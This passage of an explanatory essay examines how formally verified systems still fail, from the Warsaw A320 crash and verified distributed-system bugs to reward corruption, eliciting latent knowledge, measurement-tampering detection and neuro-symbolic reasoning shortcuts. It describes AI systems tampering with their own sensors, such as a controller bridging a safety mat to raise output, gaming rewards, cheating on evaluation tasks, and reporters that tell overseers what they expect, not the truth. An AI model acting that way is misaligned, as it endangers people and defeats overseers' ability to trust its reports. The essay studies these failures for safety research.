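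The designers had used "both legs are carrying weight" as a stand-in for "the aircraft is on the ground". The shock absorbers correctly registered that the left leg carried no weight, and nobody had interfered with them. The fault was mis-modelling, because an aircraft on the runway does not always have weight on both legs. One could also say that the designers had formalised the wrong concept, as in the conveyor accident. No proof failed here, since the A320's rule was an engineering safeguard and not a theorem, but the crash shows how a proof of Jackson's form can fail. Writing formulas can hide uncertainty about meaning, but it can also expose it. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Peter Ladkin later translated the crew manual's account of the brakes into formal notation, which helped him identify ambiguities and gaps.

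### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Some software that failed did have machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, and tested the programs with disrupted networks and file systems. Altogether they found 16 bugs:

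| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *shim layer* is the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. The proof relies on assumptions about how this code behaves, and all 11 bugs in the layer came from false assumptions, so they are cases of mis-modelling. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would fetch a client's whole request. Sometimes it fetched only part, and the server crashed. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over a network that can deliver a message twice, and applied the second copy as if it were new, which could overwrite more recent data. Another bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside a request. In one test, the server then returned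 the wrong value for each of three stored keys.

IronFleet's specification had a different problem. It omitted the guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once, even if the network duplicated it. The proof was valid, but anyone who took "correct" to include that guarantee was mistaken.

The three bugs in the verification tools don't fit any of the four faults. Two could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program, one when libraries were incompatible and the other when the operating system sent the tool a signal during a run. The third stopped verification from working at all. Soundness protects only rules that have a proof, and the first two bugs could make the tools report success without one.

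Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none, whereas mature unverified systems have many known protocol bugs. Derek Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques for the same money. He has a point about value for money, but the location of the bugs is still informative. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the protocols, in parts that typically amounted to a few hundred lines of code. They then wrote tests for those parts that could automatically detect 13 of the bugs.

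The pattern has persisted. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the company Antithesis, reports faults in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Raft has a formal specification, but the programmers had to fill in what it left out. Antithesis has an interest in this conclusion because it sells software testing, though it also credits the specification with preventing many more bugs.

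### Numbers that change on the way

Hatfield-Dodds warned that a proof about a neural network is irrelevant if it treats the network's numbers as real numbers. Computers generally use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The common single-precision format can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217.

Suppose a classifier computes a score for "somebody is in the cell", adds 16,777,216 to it, subtracts 16,777,216 again, and outputs "occupied" if the result is at least 0.5. In real arithmetic the two steps cancel, so a verifier that uses real arithmetic would certify that a score of 1 gives "occupied". On the chip, the sum rounds down to 16,777,216, the subtraction leaves 0, and the output is "empty" even though a technician is inside. Nobody would design such a step on purpose, but a large network adds up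 thousands of terms of very different sizes, and a small rounding error is enough to change the output when the score is close to the threshold. The result also depends on the order of the operations, since the chip would get 1 if it did the subtraction first.

The chip's arithmetic violates the axiom $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$, as the example shows, so its numbers are not a model of the real-number axioms, intended or unintended. The real algebraic numbers are an unintended model that does obey this axiom, and a computer that could use them exactly would have given the right answer. The fault is again mis-modelling, a false claim about how the chip calculates. Engineers can repair it by proving the rule for rounded arithmetic, or by bounding the total rounding error and requiring the score to clear the threshold by more than that bound.

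Mismatched units are a different problem, because the numbers themselves can be correct. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 after a program on Earth reported the impulse from the craft's thrusters in pound-force seconds and the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. The navigation software therefore underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor of about 4.45, and the craft approached Mars too low. Even a valid proof that this software did its calculations correctly would not have prevented the loss.

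This was a failure of interpretation, since the numerals in the file did not determine their unit. The two programs' readings diverged because only one part of the vocabulary had changed. If both programs had used pound-force seconds and converted everything else to match, the craft would have flown the intended course, just as Putnam's shuffles leave a machine's behaviour unchanged. The agreed interface already called for newton-seconds, though, and a label on each figure would have exposed the mismatch.

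### World models that pass their tests

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a method in which a language model writes a world model by turning the rules of a game into a program. A planner then chooses moves by simulating many continuations inside the program. Before the program is used, it must correctly predict every step of a sample of randomly played games, about 40 in one set of experiments. "Verified" here means only that the program passed this test. But a formal proof about the planner would use the same program as its world model, so any mistake in the program would carry over to the proof.

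Aguilar Martín first looked for mistakes that the test misses in small games with complete rules, and found almost none. A check of all 5,478 reachable positions in noughts and crosses found no error that could affect play. He then built a harder case from a chess-like game on a board of 25 squares. If both generals survive for 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins; without this rule the game would be a draw. The rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5 per cent. Aguilar Martín says it decides roughly half of games between competent planners, but in a separate measurement only 27.5 per cent of such games reached the 100-move limit.

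A planner using a hand-written model without the rule played 2,400 games against a planner that had the full rules. It scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a win, while a planner with the full rules scored 0.495 against the same opponent. Models that lack the rule agree with the real game in at least 98 per cent of the positions their planners visit, so average accuracy is a poor indicator of this loss in performance.

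Programs written by a language model had the same weakness. GPT-5.4-mini made 20 attempts from instructions that omitted the rule. Nine of the programs passed the test, all from attempts where the rule never came into play in the sampled games, and their planners scored 0.345. The rule did come into play in ten other attempts, and all ten programs failed. The remaining program failed for an unrelated reason. When the instructions included the rule, all 20 programs passed and their planners scored 0.471.

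Aguilar Martín sums up the risk in a formula. Let $r$ be the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, $N$ the number of games in the test, and $\kappa$ the drop in the planner's score if the rule is missing. If the games are independent, the test misses the rule with probability $(1-r)^N$, so

$$\text{expected harm} = \kappa\,(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and $N = 40$, the test misses the rule about 36 per cent of the time. Multiplying by the measured drop of 0.091 gives an expected loss of about 0.033. Reducing the chance of a miss below 1 per cent would take 180 random games. The formula counts only rules that never appear in the sample, but a language model may also fail to learn a rule that does appear. In one test, 54 genuine examples did not teach the piece-counting rule, while including it in the written instructions worked at once. That comparison rests on one attempt per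 condition, so it is suggestive at best.

The same problem affects the guarantee of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that Dalrymple and colleagues derive from a model's error rate. The rate $\epsilon$ has to hold in the situations the policy reaches. A rate measured in random play can be far too low for a competent planner, which often reaches situations that are rare in random play. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn against inferring safety from predictive accuracy. A planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, so it can seek out the model's errors without anyone intending it to. They distinguish these failures from attacks, which include deliberate interference with what a system observes.

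One of Aguilar Martín's smaller experiments gives the relocation view some support. In a version of noughts and crosses that hides part of the board, he withheld the rule about what a player can see. The resulting program predicted the effect of every move correctly, but it was right about what the player saw in only 2 per cent of cases. More records of positions and moves wouldn't have helped, because they contain no information about who sees what. Comparing the program's predicted views with the real ones, however, revealed the error immediately.

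In another game, which he designed for the purpose, a program with a faulty method for working out the hidden facts passed a test of 2,000 random games with no mismatches in 8,156 checks. Its planner then lost every match. When he replaced one of the random games with a game played by a trusted planner, the test found four mismatches and rejected the program. But the trusted planner needed a correct model of the game. Such a model is available for a board game but not for a factory, where engineers have to watch real people and machines instead.

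### How far the record goes

A false claim, a missing rule or a faulty tool explains each of these failures, without any appeal to infinite models or the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. The orbiter and IronFleet's specification do show that people misread formal symbols, so the empirical view is too narrow if it denies that interpretation ever causes a failure. It is more defensible if it treats these two cases as ordinary misunderstandings that a conversation or a test could have cleared up.

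These cases are not a representative sample. Warsaw became a standard example because it clearly illustrates a false assumption. The MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2007) used it this way in a lecture, where he also said that bugs in code cause under 3 per cent of software failures and poor understanding of requirements over 90 per cent. Even if those figures are right, they don't show which of the two views is correct, because "poor understanding of requirements" covers both a false belief about wet runways and a misreading of the word "flight". Fonseca and colleagues caution that they studied only three systems and may have missed bugs in the parts they examined less closely. Aguilar Martín tried six rules before constructing one that was both rare and important, so his result shows that such failures are possible but not how often they happen.

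Investigators also have to decide what counts as a cause, so a catalogue of accidents sorted by fault depends on many such judgements. Ladkin and Michael Höhl's analysis of the Warsaw crash, described on a University of Bielefeld web page, found fundamental causes that the official inquiry had mentioned but left off its list. Clive Leyman, who had once been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, complained in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that people were discussing the computers' role without the numbers needed to judge whether it mattered.

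Some misreadings could never appear in a catalogue like this. Suppose a modeller takes Person to mean "warm body weighing over 20 kilograms", and no children or large animals can ever get into the factory. Her reading then matches the intended one in every state the system can reach, so no accident could reveal the difference. Such misreadings could be extremely common without changing the accident record. They do little to weaken the empirical view, since they hurt nobody, but they do mean that accident statistics can't refute the claim that the meaning of Person remains unsettled.

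A misreading can also stay harmless for years and then cause an accident. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had flown 6,721 times. On nearly all of those flights, both legs presumably took weight within a moment of touching down, so it made no practical difference whether "on the ground" meant contact with the runway or weight on both legs. On the last landing, the aircraft was in contact with the runway for nine seconds before both legs took weight.

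## What if the system can change its own observations?

At Warsaw, the aircraft was on the ground without weight on both landing gear legs, but nobody was trying to put it in that state. A system that chooses its own actions could end up in a similar state because it scores better there, for instance by disabling the sensor that keeps stopping it.

### The bridged mat

Suppose a state of the robot cell records two facts. Let *occ* be 1 if somebody is in the cell and 0 if not, and let $b$ be 1 if a wire bridges the contacts of the pressure mat and 0 if not. An *observation function* $h$ gives the signal that each state produces. For the mat, ignoring the one-metre margin around the cell,

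$$h(occ, b) = \begin{cases}\text{occupied} & \text{if } occ = 1 \text{ and } b = 0\\ \text{empty} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The intended rule is that the arm moves only when *occ* is 0. An inspector who has only the log can check a different rule, that the arm moves only when the signal reads "empty". The two rules agree in three of the four states:

| Somebody in the cell | Contacts bridged | Signal | Signal rule lets the arm move | Intended rule lets the arm move |
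|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | empty | yes | yes |
| no | yes | empty | yes | yes |
| yes | no | occupied | no | no |
| yes | yes | empty | yes | no |

No other rule about the signal would help. Any such rule gives a verdict $g(h(s))$ on a state $s$, and $h$ has the same value in the first and last rows, so a rule that stops the arm in the last row also stops it in the first, where the cell is empty and the mat works. The history of the signal doesn't help either if somebody fits the bridge while the cell is empty, because the log shows "empty" throughout whether or not anyone walks in afterwards. A week without interruptions would look suspicious only to someone who already has a belief about how often people go in.

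Adding a camera changes $h$ and makes tampering harder, since both devices must now fail together. If three sensors are each out of action 1 per cent of the time, all three are out together one time in a million provided their failures are independent, which they are not if one system benefits from disabling all three.

A system might well benefit from changing its own observations. Suppose the arm finishes ten parts a minute and people spend 12 minutes of every hour in the cell. With a working mat, the arm stops for those 12 minutes and finishes 480 parts an hour. With bridged contacts, it finishes 600. The log shows no violation in either case. Now suppose engineers train a controller to make as many parts as possible without logged violations. If the controller can drop a metal offcut across the mat's terminals, doing so raises its output by 25 per cent.

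A verifier can catch this if the world model includes $b$ and the falling offcut. It checks the rule about *occ*, finds a run in which the offcut falls, a technician walks in and the arm moves, and rejects the controller. If the modellers left $b$ out, the proof relies on their claim that the signal reads "occupied" whenever somebody is in the cell. That claim is what Michael Jackson calls an environment assertion, which is supposed to hold whatever the computer does, but the controller can make it false.

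### Rewards that nobody can check

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns to collect as much as it can. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when this reward differs from the one the designers intended. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imaginary cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor.

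In their formalism, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

For the shower, $C_s$ gives 1 whatever the true reward is. In a state without corruption, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. The *regret* of a policy is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the same environment.

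Everitt and colleagues first proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true reward and the corruption can be any functions at all, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another that has true reward $1 - \dot R(s)$ and a corruption function that produces the same observed reward. The system observes the same things in both, so it behaves the same way. Over $t$ steps, its total true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$.

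Suppose the best policy in one environment collects 90 over 100 steps and the worst collects 10. In the mirror image, the original's worst policy is the best and collects 90. A policy that collects 90 in the original has no regret there, but it collects only 10 in the mirror image and has a regret of 80. A policy that collects 50 in both has a regret of 40 in both. The two regrets always add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

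Like Putnam's shuffles, the mirror image reinterprets everything and preserves every observation. But Putnam's two readings make the same runs acceptable, whereas here the runs that are acceptable under one reading are exactly those that are unacceptable under the other. These are diverging interpretations that no observation can tell apart.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every possible corruption leaves no connection between the observed and the true reward. They therefore assume that designers have made certain states safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. But if $q$ is at least 2, there are still some families of environments in which a system that maximises observed reward has a worst-case average regret per step of $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is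 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. A system that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward does equally badly with almost any starting beliefs.

The system learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so if the shower sensor reports a perfect score in the shower, no other reading ever contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered *decoupled* feedback, in which a system in one state can also learn the rewards of other states, for instance from a supervisor's evaluation or from stories about how people behave.

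Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. An ordinary system observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. With decoupled feedback, the system observes both rewards from each state and gets 0 and 1 both times. The true rewards must then be 0 and 1, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

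More generally, the system can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can get from any state to any other and each reward is observable either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, a majority vote is always right because at most $q$ of the votes can be false. In the factory, the votes might come from inspectors at separate posts who report on the cell, and five posts would be enough if at most two could be corrupt.

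This assumes that corruption depends on where the observer is, not on what is being observed. Somebody who hangs a large photograph of an empty cell in front of the real one deceives all five posts, so the vote is unanimous and wrong. Everitt and colleagues say their assumption suits faulty sensors, but systematic human errors probably need a different one. Without any assumption about corruption, the system can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is consistently corrupt.

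### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar problem for systems that know more than their overseers. In its example, an AI guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The AI contains a *predictor*, which uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looked good.

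A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from a hacked camera must somehow represent the hacking. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. To train the reporter, they collect scenes in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. The weaker AI may tamper with sensors too, but only in obvious ways.

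Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, they would reply as follows:

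| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took it in full view | no | no | no |
| A thief took it and clumsily covered the camera | no | no | no |
| A thief took it and the camera shows a perfect fake | no | yes | none |

The two reporters agree on every labelled example, so they have the same training error and the labels don't favour the honest one. If people mislabel some scenes, the simulator has the lower training error because it reproduces the mistakes.

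More cameras might help in practice, and Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors. But they want a method that works in the worst case, and a sufficiently capable system might fool all the sensors. They also think it's a bad sign if a vault's owners need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that uses the last row of the table. Two worlds have identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one, while in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would count against a pure simulator, but a reporter's answers could differ and still be wrong.

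In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the vault problem and proved a theorem about it. They call an answer honest if the system considers it the most probable. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and the training method doesn't favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. Then the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in all situations simulates the evaluator.

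The first result shows that a simulator is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour honest systems on other grounds, such as what researchers find inside the network. Friedl and colleagues hope that others will develop such methods.

One of their examples shows why the source of the feedback matters. A weather-reporting system learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and will show "no wind" from now on. If trainers check its answers against a different station, a capable system ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from the temperature and rainfall. If they check against the jammed gauge, they will always mark "no wind" as correct.

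### Detecting tampering from the inside

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a detector can use what a predictor has learned. In its simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program that may add or remove objects, including a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed contents. When all three indicate a diamond, the case is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone, perhaps replaced by a rock of the same hardness.

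The training data contained 5,000 *trusted* programs, whose measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 *untrusted* ones. The untrusted programs included about 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones, and the detector had no labels to tell them apart. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its internal activity. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

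Their best method learned from tampering that had only partly worked. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. So they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, and hoped it would also detect tampering that had fully succeeded. It scored 0.93 on the diamond programs with a model of 350 million parameters. A probe that looked for differences between trusted and untrusted positives scored 0.91, and a method that retrained the whole model scored 0.89. When Roger and colleagues set thresholds meant to let 5 per cent of the fakes through, the two probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent. They are inconsistent about how these results compare with those of a probe trained on the true answers, describing them as close in one place and not close in another.

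The other three datasets were harder. One contained stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors. The probe for inconsistency did best there but was far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than guessing, because they tended to rank fakes above real successes. On a dataset of edited texts, the probe for inconsistency clearly beat the simple methods. On a dataset of programs with test cases, no method beat the simplest ones.

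These scores come from small 2023 models, and nothing in the experiments was trying to evade the detectors. In *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, the team called the probe for inconsistency useful but not robust. They added that fully successful tampering leaves no trace in the measurements. The method therefore depends on the model representing successful and failed tampering similarly, which the team couldn't guarantee.

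Roger and colleagues had to create the tampering in their datasets themselves, but METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up. NIST, the American standards agency, defines this kind of cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how its designers implemented it. The same kind of gap separates the signal rule for the robot arm from the intended rule.

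### A wire or an ambiguous label?

On the empirical view, tampering is a causal fact about a device. Either a wire bridges the mat's contacts or it doesn't, and an electrician can quickly check. The people who wrote the rule understood the difference between a technician and a signal about a technician. Christiano and colleagues likewise say that facts about whether a camera shows what is really happening are not "philosophically fraught".

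The theorem of Friedl and colleagues further supports this view. They assume that the trainers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. The simulator is still possible under these assumptions. Training can therefore produce a system that gives misleading answers even when the words in the question have a definite meaning, because the trainers cannot check the answers in the cases that matter.

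A defender of the relocation view can accept the theorem and draw a different conclusion. The theorem's assumptions settle what the trainers mean by "Is the diamond there?", but not what the system's "yes" indicates. It could indicate that the diamond is there or that a person watching the footage would think so, and the labels fit both. Likewise, in the factory, "person present" and "sensor reports a person" are two interpretations of Occupied that both fit the data. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the contest announcement, describes the human simulator similarly, as a mapping that translates the observations correctly but fills in everything else as a human would.

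Which view fits better depends on how the specification defines Occupied. With a written definition, the world model has separate variables for the person and the signal. When somebody bridges the mat, the claim connecting them becomes false, but the formula still expresses the intended rule, so the empirical view describes this case correctly.

Now suppose Occupied is a Level 4 learned predicate, defined by a classifier's output on camera images. Somebody tapes a photograph of the empty cell over the lens, and a technician walks in. The classifier outputs "empty", the arm moves, and the specification is satisfied. The model need not contain any false claim, because the specification refers to images and the rule about images held. The relocation view is stronger here, because the engineers relied on the training data to determine what Occupied means, and the data did not determine it for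 this case.

Still, this is a weaker kind of indeterminacy than Putnam's. Nothing in the factory could ever distinguish his matched readings, but an engineer can distinguish these two in an afternoon by taping a photograph over the lens, putting a dummy in the cell and labeling the result "occupied". To learn the difference, the classifier would need another input besides the covered camera. A defender of the relocation view will reply that the enlarged data also fit a third reading, "person present, except under kinds of tampering that nobody has staged". Whether more data of any kind could exclude all such readings is a general question about training.

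Everitt and colleagues show what would stop this sequence of readings for rewards. Their safe states help because a system in one can learn the truth about other, risky states. Roger's trusted programs and the easy scenes in the vault also come from a region where people know the truth, but the labels there describe only that region. Engineers also need either a reliable view of the risky states from somewhere else or a limit on how many of the available views can be corrupt. Neither follows from the observations, so engineers have to establish one of them by other means, such as controlling who can enter the room with the recording equipment.

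### Sensors that show when someone has interfered

Better hardware is one way to establish that a system can't tamper with its observations. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed that dangerous facilities such as biohazard laboratories should run on secure hardware that allows an action only under precisely specified conditions. It pointed to work on tamperproof chips and on shielded devices whose own sensors detect attempts to open them. Many consumer devices already contain something similar, such as the separate section of Apple's chips that stores cryptographic keys. The paper also called for proofs about the hardware, based on formal models of its design, an attacker's abilities and the outcomes considered unacceptable.

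For the robot cell, engineers could seal the mat's electronics in a box that cuts the arm's power if anybody opens it. The mat could also sign each message with a secret key. A bridged contact would then produce no valid message, and the controller would stop the arm. Both measures would protect against the wire and the falling offcut. They would also give engineers a reason to believe the claim about the signal, instead of only hoping that nobody would interfere.

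The box, however, also has an observation function. Its seal responds to light, pressure or a broken circuit, and an attacker who gets in without causing any of these leaves the seal in the same state as if no one had opened the box. The proof excludes such attackers only if its model of what an attacker can do is correct. That model is a claim about the world, like the arm's stopping time, but it is harder to test because a capable AI might find an attack that the modellers never considered.

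Sealing the sensor also doesn't protect what lies in front of it. Suppose a pallet ends up across the mat, resting on the floor on either side. A technician walks over it into the cell without putting any weight on the mat. Although nobody has opened the box or forged a message, the mat sends a correctly signed "empty", and the arm starts to move.

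## Does training fix what a learned predicate stands for?

A pallet can make a pressure mat give the wrong signal, but somebody has written down what the signal should mean. Nobody writes down the meaning of a learned predicate, so it has to come from training. Engineers could train each predicate directly by labelling thousands of images "occupied" or "empty". If a specification uses many predicates, it takes less work to label only what the whole system should have done, such as "stop" or "go", and have the system learn the predicates from those labels.

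Researchers call a system *neuro-symbolic* if it combines trained networks with logical rules. In a common design, a network called the *concept extractor* looks at an image and gives a probability to each combination of concepts, such as "pedestrian but no red light". Fixed rules then turn the concepts into a label. In DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, the probability of a label $y$ for an image $x$ is

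$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \text{ implies } y} p(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ runs over the combinations of concepts that imply the label. Suppose the correct label is "stop" and three combinations imply it. Training pushes the network to give those three a high total probability, but it doesn't matter how the network divides the total among them.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) define a *reasoning shortcut* as a concept extractor that predicts the labels as well as possible but gets the concepts wrong. A system with such an extractor can obey every rule and give the right label every time, even though the words in its rules don't stand for what the people who wrote them intended.

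### Inverted bits and swapped hazards

Suppose each image shows two handwritten digits, both 0 or 1, and the label is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right:

| Digits in the image | Label | What the network reads | Exclusive-or of what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
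| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible case, so more images with the same kind of label would not reveal the error. The error does no harm if the system only reports the exclusive-or, but if somebody adds the rule "open the valve when the first digit is 1", the valve opens exactly when it should stay shut.

In their later survey, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example from driving. A car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. This rule treats its two hazards alike, so a network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and a pedestrian whenever it sees a red light, without making a single wrong decision. Now suppose an ambulance reuses the network with a different rule for emergencies, which lets it pass red lights but not drive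 at pedestrians:

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency, concepts correct | Emergency, concepts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

A verifier would not detect this problem. Suppose it must prove "always (Pedestrian implies Stopped)" for the ambulance, and it uses the trained network to decide when Pedestrian holds, as existing tools for verifying neuro-symbolic systems do. The proof succeeds because the ambulance always stops when the network reports a pedestrian. Even though the proof is valid and the camera works, the ambulance can still run over someone the network does not report as a pedestrian.

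The survey also describes a reinforcement learning case from Umili and colleagues (2024), in which the specification is a temporal logic formula. An agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, and always avoid lava. The formula treats the pickaxe and the gem alike, so the agent may learn the two concepts swapped. The swap doesn't hurt its performance on this task, but the agent would fetch the wrong object if a later task asked only for the gem.

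These networks swap two words while "stop", "go" and "valve" keep their meanings, whereas Putnam's permutations reinterpret the whole vocabulary together. The swap causes no problems as long as every rule treats the two words alike, but the two readings diverge as soon as a rule uses only one of them.

### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato and colleagues found a way to count shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Let $g$ be the true combination of concepts in an image, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule that turns combinations into labels. A reading $\alpha$ fits the training data if

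$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every combination $g$ that occurs in the data. The correct reading, $\alpha(g) = g$, always fits. Any other reading that fits is a shortcut.

Suppose every combination occurs in training and the network is flexible enough to learn any reading. If $n_y$ combinations imply the label $y$, the network can send each of them to any of the $n_y$ without changing the label. The number of shortcuts is therefore

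$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y} - 1$$

For the two bits, each label has two combinations, which gives $2^2 \times 2^2 - 1 = 15$ shortcuts. For the car, one combination implies "go" and three imply "stop", which gives $1^1 \times 3^3 - 1 = 26$. (A network can also divide its probability among several readings, so there are infinitely many mixed shortcuts as well. For DeepProbLog and similar systems, though, the survey reports a theorem that removing all the unmixed shortcuts removes the mixed ones too.)

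The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the structure of the network, and a remedy can change any of these. Applied to the two examples, the formulas in the 2023 paper give the first four rows of this table:

| What training uses | Shortcuts for the two bits | Shortcuts for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15 | 26 |
| Labels and reconstruction | 3 | 5 |
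| Labels and one annotated combination per label | 3 | 8 |
| Labels, reconstruction and the annotations | 0 | 1 |
| Labels, with each concept read separately | 1 | 0 |

*Reconstruction* requires a second network to redraw the image from the reported concepts. It can't do this if two different combinations of concepts produce the same report, so only rearrangements remain possible. An *annotation* gives the concept-reporting network the concepts that an image really contains.

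The one shortcut left for the car in the fourth row depends on which "stop" scene somebody annotated. If the scene shows both a pedestrian and a red light, the original swap remains. If it shows only a pedestrian, the network can still confuse a red light alone with a red light and a pedestrian together, and in an emergency the ambulance would then drive on when both are present. Either shortcut can kill somebody, so it matters which shortcuts remain as well as how many.

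Reading each concept separately, which researchers call *disentanglement*, removes all the car's shortcuts. An empty road must give "go", so neither detector may respond to it. A lone pedestrian must give "stop", and only the pedestrian detector can respond to one. But this assumes that the pedestrian detector receives only the part of the image that shows pedestrians, so somebody has to find the pedestrians first. That is easy with two digits printed side by side. According to the survey, street scenes require either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which engineers seldom have, or another trained network, which makes its own mistakes.

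Sometimes adding another rule is enough to fix what a predicate stands for. Red and green lights are never on together, so engineers could add "never both RedLight and GreenLight" to the car's rules. A network that reports a red light when it detects a pedestrian would then break this rule whenever a pedestrian stands near a green light, if the data include such scenes. For the two bits, training on their sum would work if the same network processes both digits, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums but the same exclusive-or.

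### What trained networks do

The formula above counts the shortcuts that exist but doesn't show whether networks learn them. Marconato and colleagues first tested three systems, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, on data that contained every combination of concepts. One task was the exclusive-or of three bits, which has 65,535 shortcuts by that formula. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect labels. On this task, all of those runs had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of the runs had learned one.

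Reading each bit or digit separately reduced the share to zero on both tasks. The shortcut that remains for two bits doesn't work for three, because inverting all three changes their exclusive-or. This result depends on using the same reader for every bit, since three independent readers could invert any two bits without changing the label.

Separate reading was not enough once some combinations were missing. In another test, the systems learned to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, in which both digits were even or both were odd. If $r(d)$ is what the network reads when it sees the digit $d$, the even pairs require that

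$$r(0)+r(6)=6,\quad r(2)+r(8)=10,\quad r(4)+r(6)=10,\quad r(4)+r(8)=12$$

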